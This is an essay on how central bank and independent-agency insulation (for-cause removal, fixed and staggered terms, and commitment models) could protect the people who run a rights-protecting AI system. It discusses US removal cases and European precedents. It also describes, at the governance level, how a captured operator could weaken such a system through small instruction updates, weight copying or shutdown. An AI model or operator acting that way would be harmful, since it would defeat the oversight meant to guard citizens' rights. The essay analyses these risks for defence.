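# Central bank and independent agency designs as models for insulating the operators of a protective AI system

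## What insulation is for, and why an AI operator might need it

Central banks and independent agencies are public bodies that make government decisions at a distance from elected politicians. A central bank issues a country's money and sets its short-term interest rates. Independent agencies license broadcasters, police financial markets or oversee elections. Legislatures create these bodies and write their mandates, then give up the power to direct individual decisions. The arrangement is fairly new. In *The Institutions of Monetary Policy*, a lecture he gave as governor of the Bank of England, King (2004) counted 18 countries with a central bank in 1900 and 174 when he spoke.

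Insulation means the rules that make it difficult or slow for outsiders to dictate the decisions of a central bank or independent agency. Legislatures wrote these rules for people who set interest rates and issue licences. The same rules might also suit people who run an AI system that guards citizens' rights.

### A protective AI system and its operating body

A protective AI system is built to guard people's rights or the checks on those in power, for example by refusing or reporting unlawful orders. Suppose a national police force searches phone records, bank records and camera footage, and the legislature requires every search request to go through an AI system. The system checks each request for a valid warrant. If it finds none, it refuses the search and reports the refusal to a court. An officer who wants to track a journalist as a favour to a minister then has to get past the system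 as well as any honest colleagues.

The operating body is the organisation that runs a protective AI system, updates it, or does both. Running and updating involve different powers. Whoever runs the police system holds the passwords and servers, hires the engineers and decides who may connect. They can switch the system off, route requests around it, or copy its weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how an AI model behaves). Updating means approving any change to the running system's weights, instructions, tools or permissions. Someone who controls updates can leave the system running and add one line to its instructions that exempts any request marked "national security". The court would probably notice a shutdown within days because the reports would stop, but it might not notice the exemption for years. A legislature therefore has some reason to assign the two powers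 separately.

The operating body would face political pressure from ministers whose orders the system blocks, and who may also control the body's budget and its leaders' jobs. It would also face pressure from companies, such as the developer that trained the model and wants its contract renewed, or a data broker that sells police forces information the system will not let them use. Either kind of pressure can lead to capture, in which a body serves a government, faction or industry instead of its mandate.

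Five features recur in the design of central banks and agencies:

- For-cause removal allows the dismissal of an official only for stated reasons, such as neglect or misconduct. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court, in Trump v. Slaughter and Trump v. Cook, ended this protection for most independent agencies and kept it for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.
- Fixed terms, often staggered so that seats open one at a time, keep a new government from choosing the whole leadership at once.
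- Independent funding stops politicians from using the yearly budget as a threat.
- Multimember boards spread each decision over several people, so that an outsider has to win over a majority.
- Overrides are lawful procedures by which elected authorities can overrule the body.

### The commitment problem

The economic case for central bank independence starts from the commitment problem. A government announces a plan, but once people have acted on it, the government does better by departing from it. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this with a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build houses there, so it announces that it won't pay for dams or levees. But everyone knows that the government will protect any houses once they are built, so people build them and the army's engineers then build the dams and levees. The same problem arises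 with patents. After an inventor has produced something new, the public gains most if anyone may copy it, but inventors who expect to lose their patents invent less.

Kydland and Prescott stressed that the problem arises even when policymakers are competent and well-meaning. At each moment the policymaker picks the best available action, taking its future effects into account, but has no way to make later policymakers honour the expectations on which people acted earlier.

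A protective AI system would raise the same problem. A government may sincerely want the AI system its police use to block every warrantless search, because sources will then talk to reporters and civil servants will report corruption. After a bombing, the same government will want an exception for a few weeks. Sources who foresee the exception keep quiet from the start, and the country loses much of the benefit even in calm years.

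Inflation is the case that economists worked out in full. Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, built on an example in Kydland and Prescott's paper and described a government that dislikes both inflation and unemployment. A common version of the model measures output where they measured unemployment, and gives the government this loss each year:

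L = ½π² + ½λ(a(π − πᵉ) − k)²

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed their wages. Each point of surprise inflation raises output above its normal level by *a*. The government wants output to be *k* above normal, because taxes and unemployment benefits leave people working less than would be best for everyone. The weight λ measures how much the government cares about output relative to inflation.

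By the time the government acts, wages are already fixed, so it takes πᵉ as given and chooses the π that makes L smallest. Setting the derivative of L to zero gives

π + λa(a(π − πᵉ) − k) = 0, and hence π = (λa²πᵉ + λak) / (1 + λa²).

People can do this calculation too, and they come to expect exactly the inflation that the government will choose. Putting πᵉ = π into the equation leaves

π = λak.

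Economists call this amount the inflation bias. With λ = 0.5, a = 1 and k = 4, it is 2 per cent. Output stays at its normal level because nobody is surprised by the inflation, so the country gains nothing from it.

### The conservative central banker

One remedy is to appoint a central banker who cares more about inflation, relative to employment, than society does. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that this can leave society better off. If the central banker's λ is 0.1, the same formula gives a bias of 0.1 × 1 × 4 = 0.4 per cent. The table compares the outcomes, with every loss calculated using the government's λ of 0.5.

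| Who decides | Inflation people expect | Actual inflation | Government's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, year by year | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Delegate with λ = 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4.08 |
| Nobody: zero inflation is binding | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Government, after people have trusted a promise of zero | 0 | 1.33 | 2.67 |

The delegate recovers almost all of the gain from a binding promise but does less to cushion the economy against unexpected shocks. If a shock would cut output by 3 points, a policymaker with λ = 0.5 inflates enough to hold the fall to 2 points, while the delegate lets it reach about 2.7. Rogoff therefore concluded that the ideal delegate puts a large but finite weight on inflation. In *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, a paper for a December 1986 conference, he gave the example of a country that needs money to prepare for war but whose central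 bank cares only about prices.

Pohoață, Diaconașu and Negru (2023), in *The independence of Central Banks, a reductio ad impossibile*, call this banker a "Prince Charming fantasy" and object to resting a theory of institutions on one person's character. Rogoff had already answered a milder form of the complaint, that the public can never be sure what a banker really wants. He argued that certainty is unnecessary, because a government can sort candidates by their careers, friends and past statements, and choose from a group whose members are more likely to hold firm. That seems right, but it makes the result depend on who does the choosing.

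A fixed rule would leave no one to corrupt, but King argues that somebody must still be appointed because no rule stays best for long. Even a society that could bind itself for ever would not want to, because it would be promising never to learn from experience. He recommends that a legislature entrench an institution's status and purpose and leave the policy itself open to revision. For a protective AI system, the equivalent of a fixed rule is a model whose weights and instructions nobody can change. Such a system would be safe from hostile updates, but it would keep applying a surveillance law after parliament had repealed it, and nobody could correct its mistakes. Somebody must therefore have the power to change the system, and the insulation has to protect that power.

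### Taking the power back

Delegation has an obvious weakness. McCallum (1995) pointed out in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* that contracts between a government and its central bank "merely relocate" the motive to break promises. A government with a reason to break its word on inflation has the same reason to break its word on independence, which it can do by firing the banker, reinterpreting the mandate or repealing the statute.

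The model shows how strong that motive is. If the public expects zero inflation and the government takes control, it will choose inflation of λak/(1 + λa²), which is 1.33 per cent with the numbers above. Its loss falls from 4 to 2.67. In general the gain from interfering is

λ²a²k² / (2(1 + λa²)),

which here comes to 1.33. Delegation holds only if interfering costs the government more than this. The gain rises with the square of k, so if the government wants twice as much extra output, with k = 8, it gains four times as much by interfering, or 5.33. An arrangement that was safe by a comfortable margin can then fail although nobody has touched the statute.

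Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, call the gain from breaking a rule the "temptation" and the expected loss from breaking it the "enforcement". They list conditions that raise the temptation, including recessions, wars and a large public debt. In 1981 the US government owed about $1 trillion, so one percentage point of surprise inflation would have cut the real value of that debt by about $10 billion. The pressure on a central bank is therefore greatest in emergencies, when its government also has the best excuse for interfering.

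Barro and Gordon argued that concern for its reputation could make a government keep its promise. Suppose that people who have been deceived once expect the full 2 per cent the following year. The government then suffers a loss of 6 that year instead of 4. It keeps its promise if avoiding that extra loss of 2 matters at least as much to it as the immediate gain of 1.33, so it must value next year's losses at two-thirds of this year's or more. A patient government does, but one that expects to lose the next election may not, since the loss will fall on its successor. In Barro and Gordon's own version, where the benefit of surprise inflation rises in a straight line, one year of distrust is never quite enough to support a promise of zero, and the best promise that people can believe lies between zero and the full bias.

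Law and procedure can also make delegation harder to revoke. Rogoff argued in the 1986 paper that delegation can help even if the legislature may revoke it, provided that revoking it takes time. In the United States, a major change has to pass through committee hearings and debate, and those who would lose by it can stall at every step. Giordani and Spagnolo reply to McCallum along these lines in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, arguing that political institutions can slow changes to the arrangement, reduce the gain from them, or prevent them altogether. Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini, whom King cites, observe that the delay only has to outlast existing wage contracts, because surprise inflation works only on people who have already signed. Kydland and Prescott had proposed a similar delay in 1977, with a two-year wait before any new policy rule took effect.

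This is a good answer to McCallum if the friction is real. Rogoff conceded that some economists think it is not, and regard the central bank as a "mere veil" that the government will remove at the first serious disagreement. The record of central banks under pressure is better evidence on this dispute than any model.

The form of the cost matters as well as its size. Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, studied a government that announces a penalty for its central bank if inflation rises, and can later change the penalty at a cost. Rotondi (2000), in a paper also titled *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, sets out the result. The cost grows with the square of the change, multiplied by a weight φ, and the bias that remains is

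λak / (1 + φ(1 + λa²)²).

With the numbers above, φ = 1 leaves a bias of 0.62 per cent and φ = 10 leaves 0.09 per cent. Only an infinite φ would remove the bias, because the penalty for interfering rises with the square of the change. A small enough change therefore carries almost no penalty, and the government always makes one. With a fixed penalty for any interference, as in Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model of overrides, the government leaves the bank alone if the penalty exceeds the whole gain from interfering.

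Jensen also found that these squared costs can weaken reputation. With φ = 1, the government has to value next year's losses at 87 per cent of this year's, up from 67 per cent, before it will keep its word. The half-effective bank softens the punishment for breaking a promise, so the government has less reason to keep it. Rotondi replies that Jensen left out the bank's own reputation, and that high but finite costs can be enough if the central banker also has a reputation to protect. Bilbiie (2006), in *Deus ex machina*, argues that a government with these motives would not choose the ideal contract in the first place, and takes this as a reason to rely more on real independence and on reputation.

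Jensen's result suggests that the operating body of a protective AI system may be vulnerable to a series of small changes. Many organisations review large changes closely but approve small ones with little scrutiny. Under such a policy, a government that wants the police system to overlook certain cases can ask for a slightly wider definition of "urgent" in March and a new exempt category in June, without replacing the model. A minimum procedure for every update would place a fixed burden on each change, however small, but it would also slow down honest repairs.

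### Where the analogy is weak

Anyone can check whether a central bank has hit its inflation target, but a protective AI system has no comparable number. If the police system refuses forty searches one year and ten the next, officers may have grown more careful, or somebody may have weakened the system. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in a 2020 article for the Cato Institute that committing to something vague is hardly commitment at all. He wants legislatures to give insulated bodies only objectives that outsiders can monitor. An operating body could partly meet that standard with narrow duties, such as allowing no search of phone records unless the court's own register confirms the warrant. Auditors could also submit unlawful test requests to check that the system still refuses them. These tests would catch many failures, but only in situations the auditors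 had thought of.

A deeper difference is that Barro and Gordon's policymaker wants what the public wants, and part of the benefit of surprise inflation goes to ordinary people. By contrast, a government that takes over a system for checking police searches is more likely to want to use it against its opponents. Tucker notes that economics usually assumes a benign ruler who has trouble keeping promises, while constitutional theory begins with the fear of a malign one. Tools from economics may therefore be too weak to restrain a malign ruler. King doubted that a policy rule could protect anyone from a very bad government, which would simply take back the discretion the rule had removed.

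Reputation in particular may fail, because it restrains a government that expects to need the public's trust again next year. Barro and Gordon observe that their mechanism breaks down if everyone knows when the last round will be, and someone who uses police data to jail the opposition before an election may be making sure that this round is the last. Deterrence would then have to come from obstacles that take effect at the time, such as courts, divided control over the servers, or staff who refuse to help.

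Tucker has another argument for central bank independence, which applies better to AI operators than the one about inflation. Parliaments won the right to approve taxes centuries ago. A president or prime minister who controlled money creation could get around that right by creating money to fund the government or by inflating away its debts. Keeping that control from the executive therefore protects the legislature's power over taxation. An operating body that kept the police system out of the executive's control would protect the courts' power over searches in much the same way. This argument doesn't require a benign government or a numerical target.

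The same reasoning makes the operating body itself a concern. Tucker warns that a central bank can become an "overmighty citizen", and a body with sole control over what the police may search could become one too. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) goes further, arguing that some advanced AI systems are already centres of power in their own right and need checks and balances, as governments and companies do. If so, insulation without any override would replace one unchecked power with another.

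The insulation a system needs also depends on how much a government could gain by interfering with it. In the inflation model, that gain rises with the square of what the government hopes to win. Nobody has measured such a relationship for AI systems, and it may not follow a square, but the gain surely rises with what there is to win. A system that checks warrants for phone records is worth something to a would-be autocrat. It would be worth far more if it also had authority over bank accounts, border gates and military orders, because capturing one body would deliver all of that authority. Insulation that was strong enough in the system's first year could be too weak by its fifth if the legislature kept adding permissions without strengthening the safeguards. With each new permission, the legislature would need to make interference correspondingly harder. If it could not, it would do better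 to withhold the permission.

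## Removal only for cause

The simplest way for a government to take over an insulated body is to dismiss the people who run it and appoint others. For-cause removal prevents this. Many US statutes list the permitted causes as "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Under the Federal Reserve Act, which has no such list, a governor serves for 14 years unless the president removes them "for cause".

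A for-cause removal rule has to specify what counts as cause, who decides whether cause exists, what procedure must come before the dismissal, and whether a court can keep the official in office while it reviews the case. A weak provision on any of these points can undo the protection the others provide.

Suppose the director of the agency that runs a police search system has refused a minister's request to exempt searches marked "national security". If the law lets the minister dismiss her for any loss of confidence, a court can only confirm that he has lost confidence. A strict list of causes helps little if he makes the final decision on whether one applies, since he can cite "neglect of duty" in the dismissal letter. If he need not give notice or hear her reply, she may lose access to the system before she can show that the charge is false. And if she has to leave while a court considers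 her case, she may win two years later and collect her back pay, but her successor will already have approved the exemption.

### The American rule before 2025

US law on removal grew out of two disputes over unpaid salary. In 1920 President Woodrow Wilson dismissed Frank Myers, a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that a statute required. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices monopolies and unfair business practices. Both men died before the Supreme Court ruled, so the Court did not have to decide whether they could return to their jobs.

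In Myers v. United States (1926), the Court struck down the consent requirement and described removal as part of the executive power that the Constitution gives the president. Nine years later, in Humphrey's Executor v. United States, it unanimously upheld the protection for FTC commissioners, reasoning that their work was more like a legislature's or a court's than the executive's. Dozens of multimember agencies came to operate under similar protection.

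Later decisions weakened this reasoning. In Morrison v. Olson (1988) the Court remarked that the modern FTC would count as executive "at least to some degree", and from 2010 it ruled against particular kinds of protection. Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB (2010) struck down two layers of protection at an audit regulator, whose members could be dismissed only for cause by commissioners who were themselves hard to dismiss. Seila Law v. CFPB (2020) and Collins v. Yellen (2021) ended protection for the single directors of two finance agencies. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, recounts that by then the Court recognised "only two" exceptions to the president's power of removal, one for expert boards without substantial executive power and one for lower-ranking officers with limited duties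 and no say over policy.

### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. His administration argued that the statute protecting them was unconstitutional, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. A district court ordered Slaughter's reinstatement, and the appeals court left that order in force because Humphrey's Executor was still the law. But in September 2025 the Supreme Court suspended the order and took up the case, so Slaughter was out of office for the nine months before the final ruling.

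The Court gave no reasons for that step, but it had given some in May 2025, in Trump v. Wilcox, when it let Trump remove members of two labour and employment boards while their cases continued. It thought that letting a dismissed officer keep exercising power would harm the government more than losing the job would harm a wrongly dismissed officer. That comparison leaves out the people the agency is supposed to protect, who would have the most to lose if the agency were one that guards citizens' rights.

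The Court decided Trump v. Slaughter on 29 June 2026, by six votes to three, and overruled what remained of Humphrey's Executor. Chief Justice John Roberts began with the opening words of Article II, which vest "the executive power" in a president. He reasoned that if all of that power belongs to one person, that person must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises part of it. The Constitution does not mention removal by the president, so the majority relied on history, especially the first three executive departments, which Congress created in 1789. Congress had specified what would happen to a department's papers if the president removed the official who held them. The majority took this as recognition that the president already had the power of removal.

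The FTC writes binding rules, judges violations in its own proceedings and sues in federal court. The majority held that each of these activities is executive. It declined to define the outer limits of executive power, but it included any case in which an agency carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties", as most regulators do.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissented. She traced independent agencies back to the Interstate Commerce Commission of 1887 and pointed out that the Constitutional Convention never debated removal. She argued that early lawmakers and judges disagreed about removal far more than the majority admitted. She also asked why only an agency that influences monetary policy should be exempt from the new rule, and how much the Federal Reserve could change before it lost the exemption.

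Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, noted that Congress might never have given the agencies such broad powers if it had known that the president would control them. Taking the powers back now requires a new statute, which the president would probably veto. The agencies therefore keep powers that Congress gave them on the understanding that they would be independent. Congress can still slow their decisions with procedural rules, such as quorums and supermajority votes.

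### The FTC without protection

The dismissals of March 2025 left only Republicans on the FTC, whose statute allows no party more than three of the five seats. Within days of the ruling in Slaughter, the commission issued a policy statement on AI. Branch (2026) observes in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* that the statement closely follows the administration's own AI programme, including an executive order against "woke AI". The commission also asserted that its general power over unfair and deceptive practices could override certain state AI laws, but conceded that the FTC Act has no express provision for this.

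The ruling did not prompt the statement, despite the timing. Trump had ordered the commission's chairman to prepare such a statement in December 2025, more than six months earlier. By then the commission had no Democratic members who could have published a dissent. The president gained practical control over the FTC in 2025, when the courts failed to keep the dismissed commissioners at work, even though the for-cause rule formally remained in force until the 2026 ruling made that control lawful.

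### Trump v. Cook

Lisa Cook, one of the seven governors of the Federal Reserve, kept her seat while she challenged her dismissal in court. In August 2025 William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, accused her of mortgage fraud, alleging that in 2021, before she joined the board, she had described both a condominium in Atlanta and a house in Michigan as her main residence on loan applications. She denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged her. Trump announced her dismissal on 25 August. No president had fired a Federal Reserve governor before. On 9 September a district court ordered that she stay in office during the litigation, and the appeals court refused to suspend the order.

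On the day it decided Slaughter, the Supreme Court also refused the government's request in Cook's case, by five votes to four. Its opinion, again by Roberts, addressed all four parts of the removal rule. The government had argued that cause meant "any concern the President may have" about a governor's conduct or competence, and that no court could review the president's view. Cook had argued that cause meant the familiar list of inefficiency, neglect and malfeasance. Roberts found the government's definition "too lenient" and Cook's "too stringent". He required a "substantial threshold", which depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to a governor's duties. The Court did not say exactly where the threshold lies or whether the mortgage allegations would meet it.

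The president still decides whether to dismiss a governor, but courts may review the decision. Before the dismissal takes effect, the governor must receive notice of the charges and a chance to answer them with evidence and argument. Roberts called this "minimum process". An exchange of documents may be enough, and the process need not resemble a trial or include a meeting with the president. Cook won on the narrow ground that Trump had not provided even this minimum.

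The Court also held that judges can keep a governor in office during the case if she meets the usual conditions for a preliminary injunction, including a likelihood of winning. The government had argued that the proper remedy was back pay at the end of the litigation. Roberts replied that this would "significantly interfere with the independence of the Federal Reserve".

To reconcile this with *Slaughter*, the majority relied on the First and Second Banks of the United States. Congress created the First Bank in 1791 to maintain a sound currency under directors who answered to private shareholders. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the majority took the two banks as evidence that the founders wanted to keep monetary policy away from politics, and saw the Federal Reserve as the banks' descendant. The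 precedent is awkward because Congress let the First Bank's charter expire in 1811, and President Andrew Jackson vetoed the Second Bank's renewal in 1832 and then withdrew the government's deposits.

The exception also has narrow support on the Court. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. The other three votes for Cook came from the justices who had dissented in Slaughter and would have protected the FTC as well. Justice Clarence Thomas thought the mortgage allegations were sufficient cause and that, if the Court had to reach the issue, the protection itself was invalid. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw "serious tension" between the two rulings and thought the constitutional question was outside the scope of the case. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Gorsuch, objected to settling new legal questions before any court had established the facts.

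### A hearing run by the accuser

In a footnote, the Court noted that nothing prevented Trump from "trying again" if he gave Cook proper notice and a chance to respond. He tried again on 9 October 2026, when the White House memorandum *Establishment of a Committee of Inquiry to Investigate Allegations of False Statements* (2026) set up a committee to examine the mortgage allegations and recommend whether there was cause to dismiss her. Three weeks earlier, the Federal Reserve had voted unanimously to raise its key interest rate while Trump was demanding a cut. Rugaber (2026), in *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve’s Lisa Cook*, reported that the memorandum instructed Cook to attend a hearing at the White House on 5 November. The public could not attend, but the committee would publish a transcript.

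Trump chose all three members: Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, who chairs the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Keith Sonderling, his pick for labour secretary. After Slaughter he can almost certainly dismiss any of them at will, including Lucas, whose commission was once considered an independent agency. The legal journalist Chris Geidner (2026) called the arrangement a minimal process, meant to provide just enough to satisfy a majority of the Supreme Court.

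Cook's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, objected that Hassett had already said publicly that there was cause to fire her. He also complained that the White House had mentioned additional allegations without specifying them and had set no clear schedule for disclosing its evidence, according to ABC News' *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026). He added that Cook would be at central bank meetings in Europe on the chosen date. Officials warned in a letter of 3 November that the committee might "draw adverse inferences" if she stayed away. Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026) reports that three days later both sides asked the trial judge to pause the court case.

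The White House then moved the hearing to 14 December. In a letter released on 17 November, Lowell said Cook would not take part and called the panel a façade for a decision already made, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). She would consider appearing if the White House changed the panel and gave her time to study the evidence, according to EconoTimes' *Cook’s Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. In early December the hearing had not yet taken place.

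Cook has no good choice. Attending the hearing would lend the committee credibility and give it testimony to use against her, but if she refuses, the government can tell the courts that she turned down a chance to respond. The Supreme Court required a hearing without saying who should conduct it, so the president who made the accusation could appoint the panel that will assess it.

Whether this ruins the protection depends on the courts. The committee only makes a recommendation, and Cook could sue again after a second dismissal. If the judges examine the mortgage evidence themselves and apply a demanding threshold, a biased committee will have done her little harm beyond lost time and legal fees. If they defer to the committee's findings, they will be ruling on a record the White House wrote. The Court has not said how much weight such findings deserve, so nobody yet knows which approach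 the judges will take.

The procedural rule has at least caused delay. Cook was still voting on interest rates more than a year after Trump first tried to dismiss her. But notice and a hearing can delay a determined government only once per attempt, and an attempt needs little more than a memorandum and three loyal officials. In the inflation model's terms, the rule adds a small fixed cost to interfering.

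### A court that asked for evidence

In countries that use the euro, if a central bank governor's dismissal is challenged, the Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final decision, rather than the government that accused the governor. Article 14.2 of the Statute of the European System of Central Banks allows a country to dismiss its governor only if the governor no longer meets the conditions for the job or is guilty of serious misconduct. Either the governor or the Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB) can bring the challenge. The court has judges from every member state, and no single government can amend the statute because it forms part of the EU treaties.

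Latvia tested the rule in February 2018, when its anti-corruption bureau arrested Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of the Bank of Latvia, on suspicion of soliciting and taking a bribe. Two days later the bureau released him on bail but barred him from performing his duties. Rimšēvičs and the ECB both challenged the ban at the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. Latvia argued that the court had no jurisdiction because he was still governor, since the ban was temporary and part of a criminal investigation.

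The Court of Justice rejected this in Rimšēvičs and ECB v Latvia, on 26 February 2019. It reasoned that a governor who is barred from doing the job has lost the protection that Article 14.2 is meant to provide, and that a government free to impose temporary bans could use them to pressure a governor or renew them one after another. The Court considered only whether there were sufficient indications of serious misconduct to justify the ban, and left the question of Rimšēvičs's guilt to the Latvian criminal courts. Latvia had been given the chance to produce its evidence, but the documents it sent did not support the accusation, so the Court annulled the ban.

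Rimšēvičs returned to work and served until his term ended in December 2019. In December 2023 a Latvian court convicted him of bribery and sentenced him to six years in prison. He denied the charges and said he would appeal.

The Luxembourg judges' 2019 ruling is still defensible after the conviction, because a government that can suspend a central banker without showing its evidence could do the same to an honest one, and Latvia could have kept the ban by submitting better evidence. But the protection also meant that for ten months a man whom a trial court later found guilty of taking a bribe ran a national central bank and was one of the people who set interest rates for the whole euro area.

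The European rule was also slow. Rimšēvičs was out of office for a year before the judgment, and a euro-area governor has no automatic right to stay in office while challenging removal. In July 2018 the president of the Court of Justice granted a partial remedy, ordering Latvia to let Rimšēvičs name an alternate to take his seat on the ECB's Governing Council. The accused governor, rather than the authorities that had suspended him, therefore chose Latvia's representative.

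| | FTC commissioner after Slaughter | Federal Reserve governor after Cook | Euro-area central bank governor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Any reason or none | A "substantial threshold", not yet defined | Serious misconduct, or no longer meeting the conditions for the job |
| Who decides | The president | The president, with review by US courts | National authorities, with review by an international court |
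| Procedure before dismissal | None | Notice and a chance to reply, perhaps only in writing | Left to national law |
| Office during review | No | Yes, if a judge grants an injunction | Only if the Court of Justice orders it |

### Carry-over to an operating body

A for-cause removal rule protects an institution only to the extent that the officials it covers control what the institution does. Central bank officials largely do, because a committee sets interest rates by vote. The board of an operating body has only partial control. It may approve updates, but the engineers who hold the passwords and signing keys install them, and some could alter the system without any vote. A minister who cannot dismiss the board might instead arrange for a cooperative contractor to replace the head of infrastructure. The rule should therefore cover everyone with enough access to change the system, copy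 its weights or switch it off. It should also treat the loss of that access as a removal, even if the person stays employed, for the same reason that the Court of Justice treated a temporary ban as a dismissal.

An operating body's statute should list the causes for removal. Cook's case has taken so long partly because the Federal Reserve Act does not define "for cause". The list could include installing an update without approval, copying weights to an unauthorised server, sharing credentials, taking money from a supplier, and persistent neglect of duty. The statute should state that refusing to install an unlawful update is never cause. It should also settle whether conduct before appointment counts, since a hostile government could search old mortgage forms or tax returns for grounds to remove someone.

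A tribunal that the government does not appoint should decide whether the charge is true. Ministers could still make accusations, but they would have to present their evidence to the tribunal, which could be a panel of senior judges drawn by lot. There would be one deadline for disclosing the evidence and another for the ruling.

Keeping the accused in place during the review is harder to justify for engineers than for central bankers. A corrupt governor has one vote among many, and the committee can reverse a bad interest-rate decision at its next meeting. A corrupt engineer with sole control of a server could copy the system's weights in an evening, and no tribunal could get them back. Most security teams would, with good reason, cut off a suspect's access at once.

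The operating body can reduce this conflict by requiring two people for every sensitive action, so that an engineer under suspicion can keep working but can't do much damage alone. For serious cases, it could allow an emergency suspension that lapses after a few days unless the tribunal confirms it. During the suspension, the engineer's access would pass to a deputy the board had named in advance, much as Rimšēvičs was able to name his own alternate. A government might respond by accusing several people at once, so suspending a second keyholder should require the tribunal's prior approval.

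After Slaughter, the US Congress probably could not give this protection to the board of an ordinary executive agency. Whether it could protect the engineers is less clear, because the Court did not decide how far its reasoning reaches into the lower ranks of government. A different legal form might avoid the problem. Whatever form it chose, Congress could guard against the outcome Gorsuch described, in which an agency loses its independence but keeps its powers. The statute could provide that if a court strikes down the removal protection, all of the system's authority, including over phone records and bank accounts, lapses until Congress votes to restore it.

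## Fixed and staggered terms

For-cause removal stops a government from dismissing officials early but doesn't set when they should leave. A fixed term sets that date in advance, so the official leaves without anyone having to prove misconduct, and the elected government chooses a successor. A government that expects a vacancy soon also has less reason to invent a charge. But a fixed term protects an official from early dismissal only if the removal rule is also in place. Since Trump v. Slaughter, an FTC commissioner's seven-year term no longer guarantees seven years in office.

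### Length, renewal and succession

A Federal Reserve governor who serves a full 14-year term will still be in office after the president who appointed them has left, since a president can be elected to only two four-year terms. The six members of the ECB's Executive Board, which handles the bank's day-to-day business, serve eight years under Article 283 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Members of most US commissions serve terms of four to seven years.

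An official who wants a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it. The European treaty rules out a second term on the Executive Board. Section 10 of the Federal Reserve Act bars reappointment only after a full 14-year term, so a governor who joins partway through a predecessor's term can still be appointed to a full one, and until then has a reason to please the president. Lisa Cook joined the board that way in 2022, and President Joe Biden reappointed her in 2023.

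The two central banks also fill seats differently when a member leaves early. At the Federal Reserve, the replacement serves only the rest of the old term, so each seat's terms still end on schedule. At the European Central Bank, the treaty gives every new Executive Board member eight years. A member who resigned shortly before a national election could therefore let an outgoing leader take part in an eight-year appointment that would otherwise have fallen to the next leader.

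When a Federal Reserve governor's term ends before a successor has been agreed on, the governor stays on until one takes office. Stephen Miran's term ended on 31 January 2026, and he remained until Kevin Warsh took the seat in May. This avoids empty seats, but the governor can lose the job as soon as the Senate confirms someone else, and senators who like the governor can extend the stay by refusing to vote on a successor. The practice is common at other agencies too. Devins and Lewis (2008) found in *Not-So-Independent Agencies* that a quarter of the commissioners who left during George W. Bush's first term had stayed past the end of their terms.

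### How long a majority takes

Suppose a board has n seats with terms of T years, and the terms end at even intervals. A seat then opens every T/n years. If n is odd, a majority is (n + 1)/2 seats, so an appointer who starts with none needs

(n + 1)/2 × T/n = (T/2)(1 + 1/n) years.

The Federal Reserve Board has seven seats with staggered 14-year terms, so a seat opens every two years and a government needs eight years to appoint a majority of four. Without staggering, one government could appoint the whole board at once. The number of seats has little effect on the eight-year wait. With 15 seats it would still be about seven and a half years, whereas halving the term would halve the wait.

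A president does slightly better under the actual dates. One term ends on 31 January of each even-numbered year, according to the Federal Reserve. A president who took office in January 2029 and served two terms could fill seats in 2030, 2032, 2034 and 2036, and would have a majority only in the last year.

All this assumes that governors serve out their terms, and most do not. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Board* (2026) calculates that governors have served 6.8 years on average since 1936, when the board took its present form. If members of a seven-seat board leave after m years on average, a seat opens every m/7 years, and four seats, a majority, open in 4m/7 years. With m = 6.8, that is 3.9 years, slightly less than one presidential term. The Bipartisan Policy Center counted departures directly and found about one a year, which is consistent with this estimate.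 A few governors who stayed for decades raise the average, and the median is only 5.2 years. If everyone left after 5.2 years, a majority of seats would open in about three years.

*Disappearing Commissioners* (Feinstein and Zaring, 2024) collects the service records of 684 members of eleven US commissions. The table uses the paper's averages for the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets.

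| Board | Seats | Term in years | Years to a majority if everyone serves a full term | Average years served | Years to a majority at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | 7 | 14 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 3.9 |
| ECB Executive Board | 6 | 8 | 5.3 | – | – |
| FTC | 5 | 7 | 4.2 | 5.43 | 3.3 |
| SEC | 5 | 5 | 3.0 | 4.08 | 2.4 |

The ECB is better protected than its figure indicates. National leaders choose the Executive Board together, by qualified majority, so no single government could fill the four seats alone. The board also sets interest rates jointly with the governors of the national central banks.

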